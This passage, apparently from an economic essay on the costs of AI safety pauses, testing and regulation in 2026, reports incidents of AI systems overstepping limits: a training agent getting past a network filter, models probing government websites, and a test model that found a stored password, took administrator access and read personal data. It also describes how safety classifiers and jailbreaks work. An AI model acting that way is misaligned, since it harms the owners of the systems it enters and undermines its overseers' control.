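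These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that most of the financial damage from a short stop comes from the fear of another. FutureSearch thought some of that fear would remain because investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice.

The Fable order shows what a sudden stop can cost, but it is a poor guide to the cost of caution about alignment. It took away, without notice, a product that people were already using, and it affected far more users than it named. A pause in training takes nothing away from current users but delays a better model, a cost that comes later and is much harder to see.

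Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos is a better guide to that kind of cost, although the concern was again misuse. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld the model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

### Pauses after models broke into outside systems

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company stopped some training for two weeks in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause applied to the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

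The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of them would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior staff. This is a sympathetic outsider's guess, but if Freedman was right, the company's net loss was less than two weeks of training.

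The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked the decision to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The cost of such a pause is not fixed, because the length depends on how quickly the safeguards work and how much proof the company wants.

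OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

This is the table's clearest example of a precaution against misalignment, because the concern was the model's own conduct and OpenAI gave up a finished product. Its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement between versions. When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Zvi Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If that version arrived soon and behaved well, customers would have gone without a modest improvement for a few months.

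An error in a test that Anthropic ran with an outside partner left models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated, and four of them got into real computer systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, one early model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinated with each other.

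The company then paused some training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

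It's unclear how much of this effort would be wasted if alignment turns out to be easy. Better sandboxes also limit the damage when a well-aligned model misunderstands its task or a technician forgets to disconnect it from the internet. The pause would have been unnecessary only if the company could have made the same repairs while training continued.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. No incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was still not satisfied with its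 safety and security by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

It is unclear how much of the delay was for alignment. Amodei gave two main purposes, protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October also disclosed a delay of more than a month before pre-training a new model, but attributed it to the danger of theft. If theft was the main reason, most of the six weeks would have been worthwhile even if alignment turns out to be easy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which is useful however alignment turns out.

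Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial in a race". He wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese developers. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

A delay of a given length also holds back more progress when AI is improving faster. Researchers from METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that range is right, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back as much progress as a delay of 8 to 18 weeks would have a year earlier. However, the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the researchers found the evidence from Anthropic's staff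 very hard to interpret.

Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the pause and made up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so its customers had new models while the training run was paused.

A six-week delay would waste $5 billion to $7 billion of Anthropic's spending on computing only if every chip it rents stood idle, and most chips can run smaller experiments or answer customers' requests instead. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, including $252 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that it owes whether or not it uses the machines. The six-week estimate assumes that Anthropic pays the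 total in equal instalments.

Anthropic's share price can't show what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, but Tech Trenches, in an article sharply critical of the company, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that same day, which forces some funds to buy them. Even without the index change, the price would reflect only what shareholders expected to gain or lose, and the previous section's estimates are about patients and poor people who may own no shares.

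Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay.

### The running cost of safeguards

Unlike pauses, which are occasional, safeguards use computing power and inconvenience users every day. Anthropic relies heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. They guard mainly against misuse, so the company would still need them if alignment turned out to be easy. Their history shows whether safeguards use less computing power and inconvenience users less as developers gain practice.

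Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a version that adds about 1% to computing costs and wrongly refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Per million harmless requests, that is about 500 wrongful refusals, compared with an extra 3,800 refusals for the early version.

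Most of the saving comes from checking requests in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that uses more. The detector can be allowed to raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Fable 5 reversed part of this progress. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, because this safety margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. The margin also protects against *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A user with a minor jailbreak may get an answer to a request inside the margin but still not get the dangerous help beyond it.

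For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users. To get the export controls lifted, it added a filter that blocks harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no percentage for these errors, so nobody can compare them directly with the 0.05%.

The two results are compatible. Practice reduces the burden of a given level of protection, but developers may demand more protection as models become more capable. Computer security is also especially hard to filter, since defenders and attackers may both ask a model to find a program's weak points. A mistaken block now does less harm, because when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of a bare refusal.

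### Testing fees and slower work

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that safety rules would not make the United States lose an AI race with China, partly because they cost so little. He estimated that they would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, according to Rohit Krishnan's reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. Krishnan cites figures of around $25 million for testing and $25 billion for training, a ratio of 0.1%, so even 1% would leave plenty of room for other expenses.

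Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points, but he thinks this calculation leaves out the main burden, which is that other staff have to answer the safety testers' questions, wait for their approval and change their own plans. He compares this with Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He is sure that the department slows the business by much more than 2.5%, although he grants that it presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth having.

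A rough calculation suggests that delaying a release can cost a developer more than the testing itself. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise its sales by 10%, each week of waiting would put off about $130 million of revenue, five times the $25 million testing bill. A delay of a day and a half would put off more revenue than the testing costs.

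But this doesn't show that testing causes delay. A company can often test a model while other staff prepare it for release, and Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. He also thinks that much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as making a model follow instructions and stop inventing facts. Companies would do this work without any rule, so its cost should not be counted as a cost of the rule.

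Krishnan expects rules to discourage talented young researchers as well. A reader of his essay replied that most of the strong researchers he knew wanted AI companies to be careful, and that many of them had moved to Anthropic. Amodei claims that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Amodei is praising his own company, and the reader admits that his acquaintances are a biased sample, but both accounts fit Freedman's view that OpenAI's pause helped it keep staff.

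Krishnan argues that how much a delay matters depends on the kind of race. If AI soon becomes able to improve itself and a rival is close behind, every month may count. If the United States has a lasting advantage in computing power and the quality of the models matters more than how widely businesses use them, a six-month delay might be fine. The 2026 pauses can't settle how much a delay matters, because they lasted from two weeks to a few months and several companies slowed down at around the same time.

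### Missing releases and harm that did not happen

To estimate how many medicines a stricter drug law had prevented, Peltzman could compare the years after the law with the years before it. AI has no such stable baseline. If progress at Anthropic really doubled in speed within a year, last year's releases don't reliably show how many models the company would have released this year without its pauses. No one can count the products that other companies would have built on GPT-6.1 Astra, either.

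The benefits are just as hard to observe. GPT-6.1 Astra might have broken into its customers' systems, or it might have done nothing worse than the version already on sale. Safety tests gave OpenAI a reason for concern but could not show what millions of users would have asked the model to do. It is also impossible to know which later escapes were prevented by the sandbox repairs that followed the summer incidents.

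Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took unplanned or forbidden actions in tests, and some broke into websites, but Daily Sabah reported that there had been no significant consequences by the end of November. The companies paused mainly because of what more capable models might do next, so the mildness of these incidents gives someone who expects alignment to be easy only weak evidence that the pauses prevented little.

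The Fable order is the easiest case to judge, because in Anthropic's tests other models could perform the tasks that had alarmed the government. If those tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere, so the order prevented almost no harm of that kind.

### Would businesses notice a short slowdown?

An article in The National argues that a slowdown would not be bad for most businesses, because they are far from making full use of the AI they already have. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but that the use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function. It also cites an estimate by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that people used generative AI in just 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. Companies still need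 to connect models to their own data, redesign jobs and teach managers to delegate, all of which takes longer than training a new model.

The figures are for 2025, before the models in this section existed, and heavy users were behaving differently a year later. Anthropic's prospectus reports that by September 2026 existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had earlier. Some firms are clearly using each improvement, even if the average firm is not.

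Evidence that companies adapt slowly doesn't show whether delaying a new model delays its benefits, because companies could be slow for different reasons. If a company still has five years of changes to make with the AI it already has, it may lose nothing when a new model arrives six weeks late, because it wouldn't have started using the model by then anyway. But if every company needs two years to adapt to each new model after its release, a six-week delay in release also delays the benefits by six weeks.

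The article cites an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. It treats this as a sign that organisations are the bottleneck. But the result could also mean that the tools weren't good enough, in which case the programmers needed better models more than they needed time.

The argument is most convincing for office work and a pause of a few months. It is less convincing for medical research, which accounts for most of the loss in Bostrom's calculations. A pause would still delay a laboratory that needs a more capable model to design a drug, even if other firms have yet to reorganise their finance departments.

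## Do early safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

A precaution can harm patients, customers and the companies that slow down. It can also change which companies are still competing afterwards, and that effect may last longer than the worry that led to the precaution. Smaller AI firms complained about this in September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" and several of his rivals agreed. Economists have made similar complaints about other industries for more than fifty years.

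The complaint that early safety rules protect the largest AI companies can mean that the rules cost small firms more for their size than big ones, that a halt keeps every company in its current position, or that big companies get to shape the rules. Any one of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### A bill that is the same for everyone

Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 million a year, and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the requirement costs the small firm twice its annual profit and the large firm 0.2% of its annual profit. The small firm has to raise its prices, find a buyer or close, and the large one can pick up its customers.

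Duties such as writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor favour large companies because they cost a similar amount whatever the company's size. Monitoring users' conversations for signs of misuse gets more expensive as the number of users grows, so it burdens large companies too.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is more, so it can be a larger share of revenue for a small company than for a large one. A company with revenue of €50 million could in theory be fined 40% of its revenue.

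*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host content. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor, so loading a site as if from France showed which vendors it used. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the average site used about 15% fewer vendors, and most of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

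Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of the market and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and American regulators at the time called any market above that level highly concentrated. The score rose from 146 to 171, or 17%, for all vendors and from 348 to 436, or 25%, for advertising vendors. Without Google and Facebook, the score fell slightly. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's.

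The vendors' own compliance costs don't directly explain this, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a business may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems to carry less legal risk. The same could happen in AI. A hospital worried about a new safety law might buy from a developer with a big legal department, even if the law exempts the smaller developer it would otherwise have chosen.

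By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels, although the advertising market was still 6.3% more concentrated. The effect may have been temporary, or websites may have learned that they could ignore the law, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so a return to the old level may hide a lasting loss. The researchers had no clean control group to settle the question, and they trusted their first-week figures more than the later ones. The peer-reviewed journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, keeps these main findings.

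*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied small producers directly, tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and new app releases fell by 47%. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had developed.

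Losing new apps matters little if nobody would have used them, so Janßen and colleagues examined whether the missing apps would have succeeded. If developers could predict success perfectly, the law would deter only failures and the number of successful apps would hardly change, whereas if they couldn't predict it at all, that number would fall by the same percentage as entry. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in entry, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

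These numbers are much larger than those for websites, and less certain. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control condition and probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. Entry to Apple's app store also fell by about half, which counts against any cause specific to Google, but the GDPR covered Apple's apps too, so Apple's store can't serve as a control. Entry began falling on both stores before the deadline. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but a decline that started for some other reason would look the same.

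If both studies are roughly right, a rule that covers companies of every size can shift business towards the largest ones for at least some months and keep out newcomers that users would have liked.

### What a size threshold changes

The newest American AI laws exempt small firms from their heaviest requirements. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, but only Illinois requires these companies to hire an independent auditor every year.

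The table shows what the line does to the invented $10 million duty.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if everyone pays | Share of revenue if only firms above $500 million pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the threshold, no company pays more than 2% of its revenue, and the small firm that would have lost a fifth of its income loses nothing. The remaining unfairness is between mid-sized and giant developers.

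A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay small. With a 10% profit margin, a firm earns $50 million on revenue of $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold and has to pay for the duty, it needs $600 million in revenue to earn as much. In an ordinary industry, some firms would stop growing just below the threshold. This probably matters less in AI, because successful developers grow so fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $500 million in revenue about every three days.

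According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, SB 315 also puts some lighter duties on smaller developers, because these apply to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the rule about affiliates, if a large company buys a small developer to relieve it of its costs, the small developer has to meet the full duties.

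The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. A penalty this small doesn't deter newcomers from entering the market or incumbents from breaking the rules. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and pay for audits follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. There is therefore no evidence yet of what the law costs in practice.

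Compliance costs are unlikely to keep competitors out of frontier AI, though, because a company that can spend billions of dollars training a model can also afford an auditor. The GDPR is a better guide to a future law that also covers the many small firms that adapt existing models or build products on them.

### Who gains from a freeze

Smaller developers were more worried in September about a halt to development. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* collects their objections. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer of open-source AI backed by the United Arab Emirates, thinks "whoever has the strongest model today" would dominate the market after an industry-wide freeze. He estimates the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company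 Cohere, said a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

All of these companies compete with the ones that want to slow down, so they have a stake in the answer. Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, doesn't sell AI but took the same side. He said that when powerful incumbents lock up a market, upstarts can no longer compete on quality or service and must either sell themselves to an incumbent or go out of business.

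Whether a freeze protects the largest AI companies depends on who has to stop. Suppose a leader is two months ahead of a close rival and six months ahead of a follower, and all three are improving at the same speed. Some of them then stop work for four months.

| Who stops for four months | Close rival afterwards | Follower afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2 months behind | 6 months behind |
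| All three | 2 months behind | 6 months behind |
| The leader and the close rival | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| Only the leader | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind |

If everyone stops, the follower stays exactly as far behind as it was when the freeze began. So Bellamy's objection must also assume that the follower would otherwise have caught up. That's plausible in AI, because the lead has changed hands often and copying a discovery is easier than making one. During a freeze, the follower could neither overtake the leader nor catch up by copying its new discoveries.

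If only the companies at the frontier stop, the follower gains four months, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. A rule against exceeding the capability of today's best models would let every smaller company catch up to that level. After six months of it, Bellamy's institute would be level with OpenAI, at least in model quality. There is also little safety reason to stop a company from building something its competitors already sell. The lock-in objection is therefore a good argument against a blanket freeze but a weak one against a cap on the frontier.

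Frosst's point about capital and distribution holds in either case, since the leaders would keep their data centres and customers during a halt to training. The six months that would let a small company catch up would also give the leaders time to sign more long contracts.

### How much a short lag helps

Bellamy's six months is a typical figure. Open (or "open-weight") models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. That estimate is a year old, and an average over many benchmarks can understate the gap on difficult work. But even a six-month gap would mean that today's strongest model has a free or cheap equivalent by next spring, if its competitors can keep working and publishing.

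Precautions could do the most damage to competition if they lead to rules against the largest companies' cheaper rivals. In *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says a slowdown invites regulation against open-weight and Chinese models, which undercut the big companies' prices. Her comments also suggest a financial motive for slowing down. Training new models costs billions of dollars, and most business customers don't use the newest ones, so a company preparing to sell shares could improve its profits by selling the models it already has.

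If Mikhailov is right about customers, Bellamy is partly wrong. A company doesn't dominate a market by owning the strongest model if most buyers are content with an older one. What would protect the leaders is a limit on cheap substitutes, and a freeze on the frontier doesn't impose one by itself. A limit on open models does. (The same article cites an index from the payments company Ramp, according to which the top 1% of businesses bring in the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from enterprises. Those few heavy users may well care about having the best model.)

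If alignment turns out to be easy, limits on open models would remove the main force that keeps prices down without preventing any catastrophe from misalignment, though they might still prevent misuse.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

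Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. The plaintiffs say most of the agreement was made on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several AI companies, that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The suit therefore shouldn't affect the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced separately during the year.

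The plaintiffs may find it difficult to prove an agreement from public posts. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but he promised to copy Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators and named no slower schedule. The court hasn't yet decided whether there was an agreement. In October, Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the suit by invoking arbitration. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI leave the suit.

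Amodei anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while they lobby for regulation, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration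 And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thinks existing law is good enough, and offered to meet any AI company with a concern.

Antitrust law probably allows AI companies to cooperate on safety research but not to agree on a slowdown. A 2014 government statement lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of known threats. Mondaq's article points out that this precedent doesn't necessarily cover an agreement about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a joint slowdown would require.

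If alignment is easy, the subscribers have a fair complaint, since they would wait longer for better products and get no protection in return. If it is hard, the agreement would protect them along with everyone else. The threat of such suits pushes careful companies towards stopping alone, which has a different drawback.

### Handing the lead to somebody else

In the example above, if only the leader stops, its close rival ends up two months ahead. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lending company Credibly, made this objection to PYMNTS, saying that pulling back gives ground to whoever keeps pushing. For most American critics of a slowdown, that rival is China. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the fears of runaway AI.

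No one has tried a year-long halt by American companies alone, but it could use up their lead over the main Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months at most. But catching up could take longer, because developers who learn by imitating the most advanced models make slower progress when those models stop improving.

Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept the objection and want China included in the agreement. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until Washington and Beijing can both ensure that the most advanced AI will stay under human control. Amodei wants any deal with China to have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating wouldn't pose a mortal military threat. Chinese state media distrust Amodei's motives. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google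 face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, which called the proposal a club with membership rules "drafted before the guest list is announced" and noted that Amodei's essay also spoke of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead.

If alignment is hard, a careless rival who takes the lead may build an AI that nobody controls, including the rival. If alignment is easy, the rival's AI will do what the rival intends, so it matters who the rival is. In the Windows on Theory essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard hopes that the United States and China can both prosper, but holds that a world dominated by China under its present government would not be free. Someone who shares that view and expects alignment to be easy has a strong reason to oppose a one-sided halt. That reason is weaker for someone who trusts neither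 government.

### Who writes the rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the regulation then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people an extra dollar a year and brings 10 companies $30 million a year each. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists to support the rule, while customers have little reason to spend an afternoon opposing it to save a dollar.

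Stigler listed what industries tend to want from a government: money, control over who may enter, limits on substitutes, and help fixing prices. In AI safety policy, licences could control entry, restrictions on open-weight models could limit a substitute, and an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown could let competitors agree on output. This is what Ferguson meant when he said, as Mondaq reports, that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

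But a rule can serve an industry and still be a good rule. Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how a rule can do both in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups could both help politicians without meeting, the Baptists by giving them a respectable argument and the bootleggers in less public ways.

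Yandle's story fits the AI debate uncomfortably well, except that the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei can believe that AI might escape control and also lead a company that would profit from a rule against its competitors. The rule could do harm even if he is sincere, and he could be right about the danger despite the profit. Such a rule would give incumbents an advantage whether alignment is hard or easy, but it would protect the public only if the Baptists are right and alignment is hard.

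AI companies have also supported two California bills about private auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but one can infer little from their support alone. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm the models caused. That protection would be especially valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct. A company that planned to capture its auditors would hardly want those standards, though an established company might like the bill because it would make it harder for cheap, informal auditors to operate.

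### Industry influence that weakens rules

Incumbents often want fewer rules, rather than strict ones that hurt their rivals. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control over information that officials need.

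Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspect, but not how often it works. The best-known case does fit their suspicion. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many startups and investors, and the governor vetoed it. The big companies' opposition suggests they didn't see the bill mainly as protection against newcomers.

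The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 also looks more like weak regulation than a barrier to competitors. It is voluntary and relies on the companies to police themselves. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called it "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She also doubted that an agency could seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president. She thinks existing laws on hacking, defective products and deceptive practices apply to AI companies, and she wants the government to enforce them.

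How much each kind of capture matters depends on whether alignment is hard or easy. Weak safety rules would be disastrous if it is hard, but a minor matter, as far as misalignment goes, if it is easy. Rules that shut out competitors do harm either way, and if alignment is easy, no benefit offsets that harm. People who expect alignment to be easy should therefore worry less about companies that lobby against safety laws and more about companies that lobby for licensing rules. The evidence suggests that lobbying against safety laws has been the more successful of the two in the United States so far.

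### When AI obeys its owners

Easy alignment would mostly remove the danger that AI systems seize control from people, but a few people could still use AI systems to control everyone else. An aligned AI does what its developers intend, and their intentions may be bad.

Obedient AI might even make that second danger worse. People who want to seize power or persecute opponents have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse, resign or talk to journalists. The essay on Windows on Theory describes a hypothetical government with a data centre full of AI tax agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or quit when told to go after the government's political opponents. An AI that reliably follows orders would be much more useful for this than one with unpredictable goals.

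The essay describes many AI policies as a choice between control and distribution. Restricting advanced models to governments or trusted companies makes misuse harder but concentrates power, while distributing them widely spreads power but makes misuse easier. The essay argues that neither extreme would end well and that safety restrictions should address specific, measurable risks. It urges particular caution about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few. It also calls for courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so they can keep watch on those in power.

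Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is a mild example of the tension between safety and competition. It kept a dangerous hacking tool from criminals, but it also gave a few organisations a capability that their competitors lacked.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly this can affect the case for a precaution. Suppose a licensing system cuts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI from 20% to 15% in the hard world. In both worlds, it also raises the chance that a small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power by one percentage point, because fewer companies hold the technology. Suppose also that a takeover by AI counts as a loss of 100 units and a seizure of power by people as a loss of 60.

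If alignment is easy, licensing only adds danger, with an expected loss of 0.6 units. If alignment is hard, licensing prevents 5 units of expected loss and adds about 0.5. The added loss is slightly smaller in this case because people can seize power this way only if the AI hasn't already done so. Licensing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that alignment is hard is above about 12%. If licensing raises the chance of a seizure by three points, that threshold rises to about 34%, so a fairly small risk of concentrated power can change the answer.

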